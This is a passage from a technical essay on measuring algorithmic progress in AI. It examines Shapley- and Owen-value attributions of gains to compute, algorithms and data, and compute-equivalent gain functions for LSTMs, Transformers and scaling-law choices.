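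The score comes from 1,324 results for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Each model gets a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty, and an S-shaped function of the gap between them predicts the model's result. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Because different models were tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, they can all be placed on one scale, where GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The calculation doesn't use date or compute.

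They then assume that capability depends on training compute F as

C = k ln F + b

where k is the gain from more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of progress takes three steps:

1. Plot capability against ln F within each of three Meta families, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. Each has four models, and the average slope k is 0.168.
2. Use this k to calculate b = C − k ln F for other models. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year.
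3. Convert the rise into compute. exp(0.297/0.168) is about 6, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

The models in a family share their algorithms and data, so better algorithms cannot inflate k. This addresses the correlation between compute and date, and much of Whitfill's concern about how developers choose their budgets. But the slope now depends on twelve models from one company.

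| Models used to estimate the slope | k | Yearly reduction in required compute |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4× |
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× |
| Average of the three families | 0.168 | 6× |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× |

A low k attributes more of the improvement to algorithms and makes each unit of improvement equivalent to more compute. With the uncertainty in the trend of b included, the full range is 1× to 50× a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 slope but had no strong reason to exclude it.

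Estimating the slope k from all models with known compute raises it to 0.22 and lowers the yearly reduction to 2.7×. This k is probably too high, since models with more compute also tend to have better algorithms. An ordinary regression on both compute and date gives about 20×. Ho, Denain and colleagues consider these results broadly similar given the uncertainty, but over five years 2.7× a year compounds to about 140×, and 20× a year to about 3 million×.

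Their direct estimates of the savings were even less stable. Comparing models with similar capabilities gave reductions of 2× to 400× a year. They point out that GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold reduction were repeated every month, the gain over a year would be 5^12, or more than 200 million.

The residual b also covers more than the earlier halving time did. Benchmarks test finished models, so b includes post-training as well as better data. Every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. The extra compute these models use when answering is not part of F, so its benefit also counts as algorithmic progress.

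The central assumption is that k is the same for every model, regardless of who built it or when. Under it, better algorithms add the same amount of capability at every compute budget. If some algorithms make the line steeper instead, the compute saving at 10^25 FLOP could be much larger than at 10^21. Ho, Denain and colleagues could not test the assumption because they had too few frontier models at widely different budgets.

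## The Shapley value

A fitted formula can predict the performance of any mixture of old and new inputs, but an analyst still has to turn those predictions into shares. One way is to replace an old image classifier's date, dataset size and compute one at a time with a newer classifier's values, and credit each input with the change in predicted performance. Because that credit depends on the order of replacement, Erdil and Besiroglu averaged it over all possible orders, which gives the Shapley value.

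The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced this value in 1953, in *A value for n-person games*. He wanted to work out what a game is worth to each player when players can cooperate and each group can secure a known total. In attribution, the inputs are the players, and a group's total is the gain from upgrading the inputs in that group.

### Averaging over every order

In this invented example, upgrading compute (C), algorithms (A) and post-training (P) raises a test score from 20 to 70. The three upgrades can be made in six orders. The table shows how many points each upgrade adds in each order.

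| Order of upgrades | Compute | Algorithms | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, A, P | 15 | 15 | 20 |
| C, P, A | 15 | 25 | 10 |
| A, C, P | 22 | 8 | 20 |
| A, P, C | 39 | 8 | 3 |
| P, C, A | 24 | 25 | 1 |
| P, A, C | 39 | 10 | 1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 25.7 | 15.2 | 9.2 |

Every row sums to 50, so the averages do too, apart from rounding. Compute gets 51% of the gain, algorithms 30% and post-training 18%.

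The general formula for the Shapley value of input i is

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, including the empty set. As before, v(S) is the score when the inputs in S are new. n is the number of inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and n! is the number of orders in which n inputs can be upgraded. The second bracket is what input i adds to the inputs in S. The first is the fraction of orders in which exactly those inputs come before i.

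For compute, nothing comes before it in two of the six orders, only algorithms in one, only post-training in one, and both in two. Its value is therefore

(1/3 × 15) + (1/6 × 22) + (1/6 × 24) + (1/3 × 39) = 25.7

The formula requires a score for each combination of inputs, not a separate experiment for each order in which they can be added. Ten inputs have about 3.6 million orders but only 1,024 combinations.

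### Four axioms and one answer

Other methods also produce shares that sum to 50. The usual argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only method that satisfies four axioms. Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, lists them as efficiency, symmetry, null player and additivity:

- Efficiency: the shares sum to the whole gain. The add-one-in contributions fail this test because they sum to 24, and the leave-one-out contributions fail it because they sum to 84.
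- Symmetry: two inputs that make the same difference in every combination get the same share. Upgrading in a fixed order fails on the software benchmark that needs both compute and post-training, because one input gets all 40 points.
- Null player: an input that never changes the score gets nothing. Always dividing the gain equally among the inputs fails this test.
- Additivity: if the total score is the sum of the scores on two tests, an input's share of the total gain is the sum of its shares on each test.

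Additivity rules out some methods that seem reasonable, such as dividing the gain in proportion to leave-one-out contributions. On the software benchmark, that method gives compute and post-training 20 points each. Suppose new compute raises the score on a second test by 10 points and post-training has no effect on it. Compute gets all 10, for a total of 30 against 20 for post-training. But if the analyst adds the two tests' scores together first, the leave-one-out contributions are 50 and 40, and dividing the 50-point gain in that proportion gives 27.8 and 22.2. The Shapley values are 30 and 20 either way.

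Shapley's own list had three axioms, because one of them combined efficiency with the null-player condition. Additivity is probably the hardest of the four to justify, but it can be replaced. Hart reports that in 1985 Young replaced additivity and the null-player condition with a single requirement that an input's share depend only on what that input adds to each combination. The Shapley value is still the only method that meets this requirement along with efficiency and symmetry.

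### Dividing each interaction equally

*Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) explains that the Shapley value can also be calculated by dividing each interaction term equally among the inputs involved. Game theorists call these terms Harsanyi dividends. The seven terms for the invented scores divide as follows.

| Part of the gain | Points | Compute | Algorithms | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 15 | 15 | – | – |
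| Algorithms alone | 8 | – | 8 | – |
| Post-training alone | 1 | – | – | 1 |
| Compute and algorithms | 7 | 3.5 | 3.5 | – |
| Compute and post-training | 9 | 4.5 | – | 4.5 |
| Algorithms and post-training | 2 | – | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 8 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Total | 50 | 25.7 | 15.2 | 9.2 |

Most of post-training's 9.2 points come from its interactions, since it adds only 1 point by itself.

The Shapley values are the same if we start from the new model and remove inputs, but the interaction terms change. The loss from removing compute alone is 39, its two pair terms are −15 and −17, and the three-way term is 8. Compute's share is 39 − 7.5 − 8.5 + 2.7 = 25.7, as before.

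The same table shows why only one method can satisfy the four axioms. Consider the 9 points that appear only when compute and post-training are both new. Algorithms make no difference to these points, so they get none of them under the null-player axiom. Compute and post-training make the same difference, so they get 4.5 each under symmetry and efficiency. The same reasoning determines the split in every other row, and by additivity each component's total is the sum of its shares. *The Shapley Value* (Narahari, 2012) gives a full proof along these lines.

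Shapley originally proved that the division is unique for games in which separate groups never lose by joining together. AI inputs can break that condition. In the earlier example, more compute and better post-training each added 10 points alone but only 12 together, because they fixed mostly the same arithmetic mistakes. *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value* (Dubey, 1975) proves uniqueness for all games, so overlapping inputs like these also have a unique division, which in this example is 6 points each.

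Equal division is one way to allocate the dividends. *Beyond Shapley Values* describes a family of methods that divide them by other weights and still allocate the full gain. The accountant who divided the software benchmark's 40 points by cost used unequal weights of this kind, which violate symmetry.

### Shares of progress in image classification

Erdil and Besiroglu used the Shapley value to divide the rise in ImageNet accuracy predicted by their fitted formula among a classifier's year, its training compute and the number of images in its training set. The year stands in for algorithms. Accuracy is the share of images for which the classifier's first choice of label is correct.

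| From AlexNet to | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64.9% | 35.1% | – |
| ResNeXt-101 | 70.6% | 29.3% | – |
| BiT-L | 40.8% | 47.2% | 12.1% |

Data is a null player in the first two rows because the size of the training set did not change, so its share is zero. Algorithms get most of the credit for the two earlier classifiers, while compute has the largest share for BiT-L.

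Epoch AI summarises the overall result as roughly 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data. These figures describe the comparisons between AlexNet and the study's most recent classifiers. When the comparisons start from ResNet-50 or ResNeXt-101 instead of AlexNet, data's share is 21% to 28%.

The fitted coefficients show where the shares come from. With σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), the formula is

accuracy = σ(0.889 + 0.159t + 0.154 ln c) × σ(1.783 + 0.019t + 0.063 ln d)

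where t is the number of years since 2012, and c and d are compute and the number of images as multiples of AlexNet's. AlexNet used 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP and 1.28 million images. For a classifier from 2015 with six times AlexNet's compute and the same number of images, which is roughly the case of ResNet-50, the formula predicts:

| | AlexNet's compute | Six times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 algorithms | 60.7% | 65.3% |
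| 2015 algorithms | 68.8% | 72.3% |

New algorithms add 8.1 percentage points if counted first and 7.0 if counted last. Compute adds 4.6 points if counted first and 3.5 if counted last. The averages are about 7.6 and 4.1 points, or 65% and 35% of the gain, which agrees with the published shares for ResNet-50. The order matters little here because the interaction is small. The algorithms' share would be 70% if they were always counted first and 61% if always counted last.

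These shares divide the predicted gain of 11.6 points, and the actual gain was larger. The paper's figure of 23.7 points for the reduction in error from AlexNet to ResNet-50 seems to be a mistake, because its figures of 24.2 points from AlexNet to BiT-L and 10.4 from ResNet-50 to BiT-L imply 13.8. This should not affect the shares, since Erdil and Besiroglu calculated them from predictions.

They also split the algorithmic share into better use of compute and better use of data. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, better use of compute accounts for 59.7% of the total gain and better use of data for 5.2%. The coefficients on t are consistent with this, since each year adds 0.159 to the compute side of the formula and only 0.019 to the data side.

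### Shares of progress in language models

Ho and colleagues applied the same method to language models, dividing the predicted reduction in perplexity among four inputs. Two of these, parameter scaling and data scaling, are the effects of a larger model and a larger training dataset, and together they count as growth in compute. The other two, parameter efficiency and data efficiency, are the effects of getting more from each parameter and each token, and they count as algorithmic progress.

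The shares in the table come from the paper's first version. The starting points are a recurrent neural network (RNN) from 2012 and an early Transformer language model from 2018. The LSTM in the table, which is a type of RNN, dates from 2016.

| Comparison | Parameter scaling | Data scaling | Parameter efficiency | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN to LSTM | 12.7% | 46.5% | 4.9% | 35.9% |
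| RNN to GPT-3 | 48.6% | 32.4% | 2.1% | 16.8% |
| Transformer to GPT-3 | 56.8% | 35.9% | 0.8% | 6.4% |

The share of the gain due to algorithms, which is the sum of the two efficiency columns, is 41% from the RNN to the LSTM, 19% from the RNN to GPT-3 and 7% from the Transformer to GPT-3. Across all twelve pairs of models in the paper, Epoch AI estimates that compute and training data contributed 60% to 95% of the gain and algorithms 5% to 40%.

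Both efficiency inputs depend on the publication date. To separate them, the calculation has to include hypothetical models that use parameters as efficiently as a 2021 model but use text only as efficiently as a 2012 model, and vice versa.

Data efficiency's share is seven or eight times that of parameter efficiency in every row of the table, largely because the fitted yearly improvement is 0.036 in the data term and 0.004 in the parameter term. This split deserves little confidence because the fit barely distinguishes between the two kinds of efficiency.

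### Why the algorithmic share falls

Algorithms get a smaller share in later comparisons for both kinds of model. In image classification, their share is 70.6% from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 but 24.9% from ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L. Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that algorithms mattered more in the early years and compute more in the later ones.

Ho and colleagues think algorithms' share fell because developers increased compute faster than algorithms improved, especially after GPT-2 appeared in 2019. The share can fall even if algorithms keep adding the same amount each year, because compute's contribution can grow.

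In support, they report that compute grew by an average of 9% a year between the Transformer and GPT-3, and by 2% a year between the RNN and GPT-2. These can't be ordinary growth rates, because the same paper puts the doubling time of training compute at six months. The percentages may refer to growth in the logarithm of compute.

They considered two other explanations. The Transformer might have been a pivotal invention, with later advances mattering less, or algorithmic innovation might have slowed down in general. Either would mean slower algorithmic progress in recent years, so they refitted their formula with one rate of progress before a cutoff year and another after it. The estimated rate was slightly faster after a cutoff at the start of 2018, soon after the Transformer's introduction. The median estimate was also faster after each of the other cutoffs they tried, from 2016 to 2020,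 though usually only slightly.

That is some evidence against a large slowdown, but Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their test could miss smaller changes. The Shapley shares can't help to choose between the explanations, because the formula behind them assumes a constant rate of algorithmic progress. Even if progress really slowed, the predictions would not show it. Algorithms' share can fall in later comparisons only because of how much time passed, how fast models and datasets grew, and how the formula converts these into perplexity.

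### The shares inherit the errors of the fit

Both studies applied the Shapley value to predicted scores rather than measured ones. With three inputs, the calculation uses eight predictions, only two of which correspond to models that developers built. With four inputs, it uses sixteen, and still only two correspond to such models. Averaging over every order of the inputs keeps the shares from depending on any one order, but it does not correct errors in the predictions.

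Both formulas use the date to represent algorithms, so the shares are also a poor measure of particular designs. The 64.9% for ResNet-50 reflects the field's average progress in the years after AlexNet. Any classifier from the same date with the same compute and data would get the same shares, however good its design was. The 41% for the step from the RNN to the LSTM likewise represents four years of average progress, not the measured benefit of switching to the LSTM.

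Uncertainty in a single coefficient can change the shares greatly. In the formula for image classifiers, the yearly improvement in the use of compute is 0.159, with a reported interval of 0.028 to 0.212. In the example with six times AlexNet's compute, the low end of that interval reduces the algorithmic share from 65% to 29%, and the high end raises it to 71%. This calculation holds the other coefficients fixed, but a real refit would change them too. If the fit attributes to compute some of the gain from better algorithms, for instance because both grew over the same years, compute's Shapley share will also be too large.

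Erdil and Besiroglu warn that their formula may fail for combinations far from those in their data. It even predicts the accuracy of a classifier that has more training images than FLOP, although processing an image takes at least one operation. The Shapley calculation relies on unusual combinations whenever the two models differ greatly. Comparing AlexNet with BiT-L, for example, requires the accuracy of a classifier with BiT-L's training images and AlexNet's compute.

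## What a Shapley share depends on

For a given table of scores, only one set of shares satisfies the four axioms. But the axioms do not specify how to divide a system into inputs, what scale to measure the gain on, or what score to enter for a combination that nobody has built. Changing any of these can change the shares even if the old and new systems stay the same. The symmetry axiom, which splits interactions equally, is also open to dispute.

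### Merging and splitting inputs

An input's Shapley value can depend on how the other inputs are grouped. In the invented table of eight scores, compute's value is 25.7 of the 50 points. If an analyst merges algorithms and post-training into one input called software, only four of the scores matter: 20 for the old system, 35 with new compute, 31 with new software and 70 with both. Compute adds 15 points if it comes first and 39 if it comes last, so its value rises to the average of the two, 27. Software gets 23, less than the 24.3 that algorithms and post-training had together.

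The change comes entirely from the 8 points that appear only when all three inputs are new. Compute gets a third of those points when there are three inputs and half when there are two. Any input's share rises in the same way when an analyst merges the other two.

Splitting an input can have a bigger effect. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) examined Shapley values that explain a trained model's predictions, with the model's features as the players. They showed that listing a duplicate of one feature as another player changes the other features' shares, even if the predictions stay the same.

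The same thing can happen with AI inputs. Suppose the new software consists of two text filters that remove the same bad documents, so either one provides the whole software gain. If an analyst lists them separately, compute comes after at least one of them in two-thirds of the orders, and its value rises to 31:

(1/3 × 15) + (2/3 × 39) = 31

If the software instead consists of two parts that are useless without each other, compute comes after both in only a third of the orders, and its value falls to 23 points. The same four scores can thus give compute a value of 23, 27 or 31 points.

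The Owen value, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, prevents this. The analyst groups the inputs, then averages only over the orders that keep each group's members next to each other. If algorithms and post-training form a software group, compute can come before or after both, but not between them. That leaves four of the six orders, and compute's average over them is 27, the same as when software is a single input. Compute's value stays at 27 however finely the analyst divides software.

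The analyst still has to choose the groups, and the Owen values depend on that choice:

| Grouping | Compute | Algorithms | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No groups (Shapley value) | 25.7 | 15.2 | 9.2 |
| Algorithms with post-training | 27.0 | 14.5 | 8.5 |
| Compute with post-training | 25.0 | 16.5 | 8.5 |
| Compute with algorithms | 25.0 | 14.5 | 10.5 |

AI inputs have no agreed hierarchy, unlike the income sources in *Decompositions of inequality measures from the perspective of the Shapley–Owen value* (2022), where each primary source is made up of secondary ones. The four inputs that Ho and colleagues used for language models could form a compute group (more parameters and more text) and an algorithm group (better use of each). They could equally form a parameter group and a text group, which would match the two terms of the scaling law.

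### The scale of the gain

Ho and colleagues calculated their Shapley shares "in linear space": they divided the fall in perplexity itself, not in its logarithm. Compute accounted for about 60% to 95% of the gain, depending on the pair of models. But compute's share is 58% on a logarithmic scale when calculated from their estimates of a million-fold growth in compute and a 22,000-fold algorithmic gain. The difference in scale seems the obvious explanation, and a simple example can test it.

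Suppose a model's loss depends only on its effective compute:

L = 4.605 × (effective compute)^−0.05

The exponent is close to the one in Ho and colleagues' fit, where loss falls roughly as compute to the power of −1/20. The other number is invented, and it sets the old model's perplexity at 100 for an effective compute of 1. A million times as much compute would lower the perplexity to 10.1, algorithms 22,000 times as efficient would lower it to 16.3, and both together would lower it to 4.1.

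Compute therefore removes 89.9 points of perplexity if it comes first and 12.3 if it comes last. The average, 51.1, is 53% of the total fall. Switching from logarithms to perplexity reduces compute's share from 58% to 53%, so the choice of scale can't explain why the published shares are above 58%. Whichever upgrade comes first accounts for most of the fall in perplexity, so averaging over both orders brings the two shares closer together.

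Another pair of models is three years apart, and the later one uses 10,000 times as much compute. At a halving time of 7.5 months, algorithms would become 28 times as efficient in that time. The table shows compute's share for both pairs. In the last column, compute is split into two inputs, model size and amount of text, as in Ho and colleagues' analysis. Both inputs grow by the same factor, and the column gives the sum of their shares.

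| Growth in compute and in algorithmic efficiency | Logarithms | Perplexity | Perplexity, compute as two inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000× and 22,000× | 58% | 53% | 62% |
| 10,000× and 28× | 73% | 68% | 72% |

Changing the pair raises compute's share by 10 to 15 percentage points. Splitting compute into two inputs raises it by 4 to 9 points, enough to move compute's share for the first pair from below 58% to above it. The example is simpler than the real fit, which has separate terms for parameters and text, so these figures indicate only the direction and rough size of each effect.

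The published shares also vary widely between pairs of models. All twelve of Ho and colleagues' comparisons use the same scale and the same four inputs, but compute's share ranges from 59% for the step from the 2012 RNN to the 2016 LSTM to 95% for the step from the 2018 Transformer to GPT-2. If compute and algorithms both followed their average trends, compute's share would be about 58% on the logarithmic scale, regardless of when the models were released. A much higher share means compute grew unusually fast relative to algorithms between the two models.

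Erdil and Besiroglu tested the effect of the measurement scale by repeating their calculation for image classifiers with accuracy, p, converted to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). This scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The shares in two rows of their table sum to 98.6% and 103.1% instead of 100%, so those rows must contain errors. In the other rows, the change of scale moves no share by more than 2.4 percentage points. The choice of classifiers has a far larger effect, moving the algorithmic share between 25% and 71%.

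Other changes of scale can make the shares almost meaningless. In raw units of effective compute, the million-fold and 22,000-fold gains each get 50%, because nearly all of the 22-billion-fold increase comes from their interaction, which the Shapley value splits equally. If algorithms had become only 100 times as efficient, compute would still get just 50.5%. Similarly, Kumar and colleagues prove that when a model multiplies together independent features that average zero, every feature gets the same share, however large its value.

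A defender of the method can reply that different scales suit different questions. A forecaster projecting compute and algorithmic efficiency separately needs a logarithmic scale, because the two contributions then add up without an interaction. Someone who cares about how many images a classifier gets right has a reason to divide accuracy instead. Either way, anyone who reports a share needs to state its scale.

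### Systems that nobody could have built

The published shares also depend on predictions about systems unlike any developers have built, such as a model with 2012 algorithms but GPT-3's size and training text.

Kumar and colleagues object to the same property of Shapley explanations of predictions. In their example, a model's third feature is always the product of the first two. To measure what the first two contribute, a common method keeps their values and draws the third independently, so it almost always differs from their product. The training data contained no such cases, so the explanation depends partly on how the model extrapolates. They cite Slack and others, who exploited this by building models that discriminate illegally on realistic cases but behave differently on the artificial ones, so that the explanations make them look fair.

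Some of the missing AI systems could in principle be built, but would be expensive. A developer could train a 2012 design on a 2021 budget, just as Fichte and colleagues ran old solvers on a new computer. But the old algorithms might not be able to use the new compute. If they could not use it at all, new compute would add points in the invented table only when combined with new algorithms, and its Shapley value would fall from 25.7 to 16.7. Other combinations are impossible. If a model that needed the new compute wrote the text in the new training data, nobody could have had that data with only the old compute.

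*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) argues that some sets of features should not count when explaining a prediction, whereas game theory accepts every group of players. The paper gives this difference as one reason why Shapley values can assign zero to a relevant feature and a nonzero value to an irrelevant one.

An analyst could leave out the orders that pass through impossible systems. Kumar and colleagues discuss a proposal of this kind by Frye, Feige and Rowat, who give up symmetry and average only over certain orders, such as those that place causes before their effects. Suppose the new post-training works only on a model with the new compute. Dropping every order in which post-training comes before compute leaves three of the six orders:

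| | Compute | Algorithms | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six orders | 25.7 | 15.2 | 9.2 |
| Compute before post-training | 17.3 | 16.0 | 16.7 |

Surprisingly, compute loses a third of its credit because it is a prerequisite. When two inputs reinforce each other, the later one is credited with the joint gain. Frye and colleagues had a different case in mind, in which one feature fully determines another. In that case, the earlier feature gets all the credit because the later one adds nothing new.

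The analyst can instead weight the orders, which is less drastic than excluding some. If the orders with compute before post-training receive 90% of the weight, compute gets 19.0 points, but the analyst must then justify the 90%. Kumar and colleagues see a significant limitation of Frye's method in how sensitive the shares are to what the analyst already believes about the causes.

Another way to avoid strange combinations is to fill in missing features with values that usually accompany the known ones. For AI inputs, this would mean pairing 2021 compute with whatever algorithms developers with that much compute normally use, rather than with 2012 algorithms. Compute would then get credit for algorithms that tend to accompany it. If every system with new compute also had new software, and vice versa, knowing that a system had either one would be enough to predict a score of 70, and each input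 would get 25 points regardless of what the mixed systems could do. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two approaches a catch-22.

A better remedy, when the records allow it, is to break a long comparison into shorter ones. In the perplexity example, a single comparison gives compute 53% of the gain. Suppose a model existed halfway along, with a thousandfold increase in compute and the square root of the full algorithmic gain. Dividing the gain in each half separately and adding the results gives compute 56%. As the steps get smaller, the share approaches 58%, the same as on the logarithmic scale, because the mixed systems in each step become more like ones that developers built. The share now depends on the path that compute and algorithms took between the two models, but that path is a historical fact.

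### Splitting interactions equally

Even with a complete table of real scores, the Shapley value gives each input an equal part of every interaction involving it. Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner’s Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, illustrate this with the formula

Y = β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + β₃X₂X₃

The last term requires both X₂ and X₃. X₂ receives β₂X₂ plus half of the last term, and X₃ receives the other half. Audoly and colleagues find this intuitive, because the last term appears in X₂'s contribution in half of the orders. But the equal split comes from treating all orders as equally important, and the formula doesn't establish that X₃ produced half of the joint effect.

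Economists defend the rule mainly on practical grounds. Shorrocks (2013), in *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis*, based a general framework for studying income distribution on the Shapley value. Audoly and colleagues recommend it for economic models in which causes interact, because the shares sum to the total and don't depend on the order in which the analyst removes the causes. As with the banks' forecasts, this is a good reason to adopt a convention, but it doesn't make the shares measurements of cause and effect.

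Kumar and colleagues also doubt that people want this kind of average. They borrow an example from Miller's 2019 review of research on how people explain events. A beetle grows long wings only at certain temperatures and only if it has at least one of two mutations. Miller uses the example to illustrate the philosopher Peter Lipton's argument that people prefer to cite necessary causes. They would explain the long wings by the temperature, since neither mutation is necessary. For a beetle with both mutations at the right temperature, the Shapley value gives two-thirds of the credit to temperature and a sixth to each mutation. Yet changing the temperature would remove the whole effect, while removing one mutation would change nothing.

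The same problem affects anyone who uses a share to choose an action. In the invented table, compute's share is 25.7 points, but no compute upgrade raises the score by that amount. A large share also doesn't mean that more of an input would help. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a score of 2 − (x − 1)², which averages 0 across a population. A person with x = 1 scores 2, and x gets credit for all of it, but raising x would lower the score.

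These objections favour reporting the interactions separately, along with the range of each input's contributions. In the invented table, the three upgrades add 24 points separately and their interactions add 26. The lowest and highest contributions are:

| Input | Lowest | Highest | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 15 | 39 | 25.7 |
| Algorithms | 8 | 25 | 15.2 |
| Post-training | 1 | 20 | 9.2 |

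Because every interaction here is positive, each factor's lowest figure is its add-one-in contribution and its highest is its leave-one-out contribution. When some interactions are negative, the lowest or highest figure can occur when the factor is added partway through an order, so the analyst has to check every combination.

The ranges across orderings show how much each share depends on averaging. Compute has the largest Shapley value, but when the factors are added in the order compute, post-training, algorithms, then algorithms add 25 points and compute only 15. In the perplexity example with a million-fold increase in compute, compute's share averages 53% but ranges from 13% to 94%, so it depends heavily on the order, which the average doesn't show. In the fitted comparison of AlexNet with ResNet-50, the share for algorithms ranges only from 61% to 70%, so the 65% average is much more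 informative, provided the formula is right.

Ranges have disadvantages too, because they don't sum to the total gain and an extreme value may depend on a system that nobody could build. Forecasters who need one figure for each input can still use the Shapley value and report the range alongside it. Audoly and colleagues praise a similar practice in a study by Nakajima and Telyukova, who published their main results for one order of removal and then checked several others.

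## The choice of reference model

A compute multiplier depends on which older model is used as the reference and how much compute that model gets, even though it compares only two models and so seems to avoid many of the choices behind a Shapley share. For some pairs of algorithms, the multiplier keeps rising as compute grows. In those cases, the same series of new models can appear to improve every year against one reference and not at all against another.

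### A function instead of a number

Gundlach and colleagues define the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of a new algorithm over an old one as a function of compute, f(C), such that the new algorithm performs as well with compute C/f(C) as the old one does with compute C. A compute multiplier is the value of this function at one compute budget. If f(10^18) is 10, the new algorithm needs 10^17 FLOP to match the old one at 10^18 FLOP.

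If the multiplier is the same at every compute budget, measuring it at one budget is enough. Otherwise the improvement is scale-dependent, and a multiplier means little without the budget at which it was measured. If the old algorithm's performance levels off below the new one's, a multiplier may not exist, because no amount of compute would let the old algorithm catch up.

A scaling law shows when the function will vary. Suppose each algorithm's loss falls towards a floor E according to

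L − E = a/C^α

where a and α are fitted constants. Setting the two algorithms' losses equal and solving for the compute ratio gives

f(C) = k × C^(1 − α_old/α_new)

where k is a constant. If the exponents are equal, C drops out and the multiplier is constant. If the new algorithm has the larger exponent, the multiplier grows without limit.

New designs can also be worse at small scale. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an experiment by Andrej Karpathy, in which a miniature Vision Transformer performed poorly when given only as much compute as a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits. They compare this to choosing between an algorithm whose running time grows in proportion to problem size and one whose running time grows with its square. The first is faster on large problems, but the second can be faster on small ones if the first has a large overhead.

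### Scaling up LSTMs and Transformers

Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs at many sizes to test whether the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. The Transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had 1.6 million to 20.5 million. All the models used the same web text dataset, the same tokenizer and 40 training tokens per parameter.

They subtracted an estimated floor of 1.9 nats from each loss to get the reducible loss, the part that better training could remove. They then fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute, starting at 10^16 FLOP.

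| Model | a | Exponent α |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Retro Transformer, with older components | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The modern Transformer's loss falls faster with compute than the LSTM's. The LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4 nats, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 nats. The rounded constants in the table give slightly smaller ratios, 6.8 and 25.

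The two Transformers have nearly equal exponents, so Gundlach and colleagues treat the newer components as scale-independent. But even the small difference would matter over a long enough range. Under the rounded fits, the modern version's advantage over the Retro version grows from 1.2× at 10^17 FLOP to 2.0× at 1.3 × 10^22.

Because the LSTM and Transformer lines have different slopes, the multiplier also depends on which model's budget the analyst holds fixed. Gundlach and colleagues put the compute of notable models in 2023 at about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. An LSTM trained with that much compute would match a Transformer trained with 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP, which makes the Transformer about 360 times as efficient. But an LSTM would need 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP to match a Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which makes the Transformer about 3,600 times as efficient.

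| Budget held fixed (FLOP) | Multiplier if it is the LSTM's (arithmetic) | Multiplier if it is the Transformer's (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | 14 | 37 |
| 10^20 | 93 | 540 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 360 | 3,600 |

The two columns would be identical if the lines were parallel, but they differ tenfold in the last row, even though both come from the same pair of fits. The smaller figure is useful to someone who wants to reproduce an old model with less compute. The larger one is useful for estimating how much compute a new model would have needed with the old methods.

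### From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's

The size of an improvement can depend on scale even when the network doesn't change. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on bigger models, but Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and training text should grow about equally. Later researchers traced Kaplan's error to small experiments, a parameter count that left out part of the model, and a warmup period of the same length in every run.

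Gundlach and colleagues derived the CEG function for the switch without training any models. They assumed Hoffmann's scaling law was correct, used it to predict the loss of a model that follows Kaplan's rule, and then calculated how much compute would be needed to reach the same loss with the best split between parameters and tokens. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens. The best split under Hoffmann's law is about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens.

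| Compute under Kaplan's rule (FLOP) | Multiplier from switching (arithmetic) |
|---|---|
| 10^17 | 1.5 |
| 10^19 | 1.0 |
| 10^21 | 1.8 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 3.7 |
| 10^24 | 18 |

The two rules almost agree near 10^19 FLOP and diverge above that. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests that the correction came only in 2022 partly because the mistake made little difference until training runs became very large. Finding it also took many large, expensive runs. Gundlach and colleagues caution that for many models it is unclear which rule, if either, the developers followed, so the calculation doesn't prove how much the switch contributed historically.

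### Rebuilding the historical gain

Gundlach and colleagues then used these functions to estimate how much more efficient algorithms had become by 2023, compared with an LSTM. For mixture-of-experts, they included a constant 2× gain taken from other papers. They also reduced the gain from newer Transformer components, because their ablations had shown that the components' separate gains overstate their combined gain.

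| Change | Multiplier at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer under Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture-of-experts and newer components | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total. Ho and colleagues used past models to estimate a gain of 22,000×, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers, many small innovations or errors in their own exponents could explain the remainder. At 10^16 FLOP, they estimate a total gain of only about 20×.

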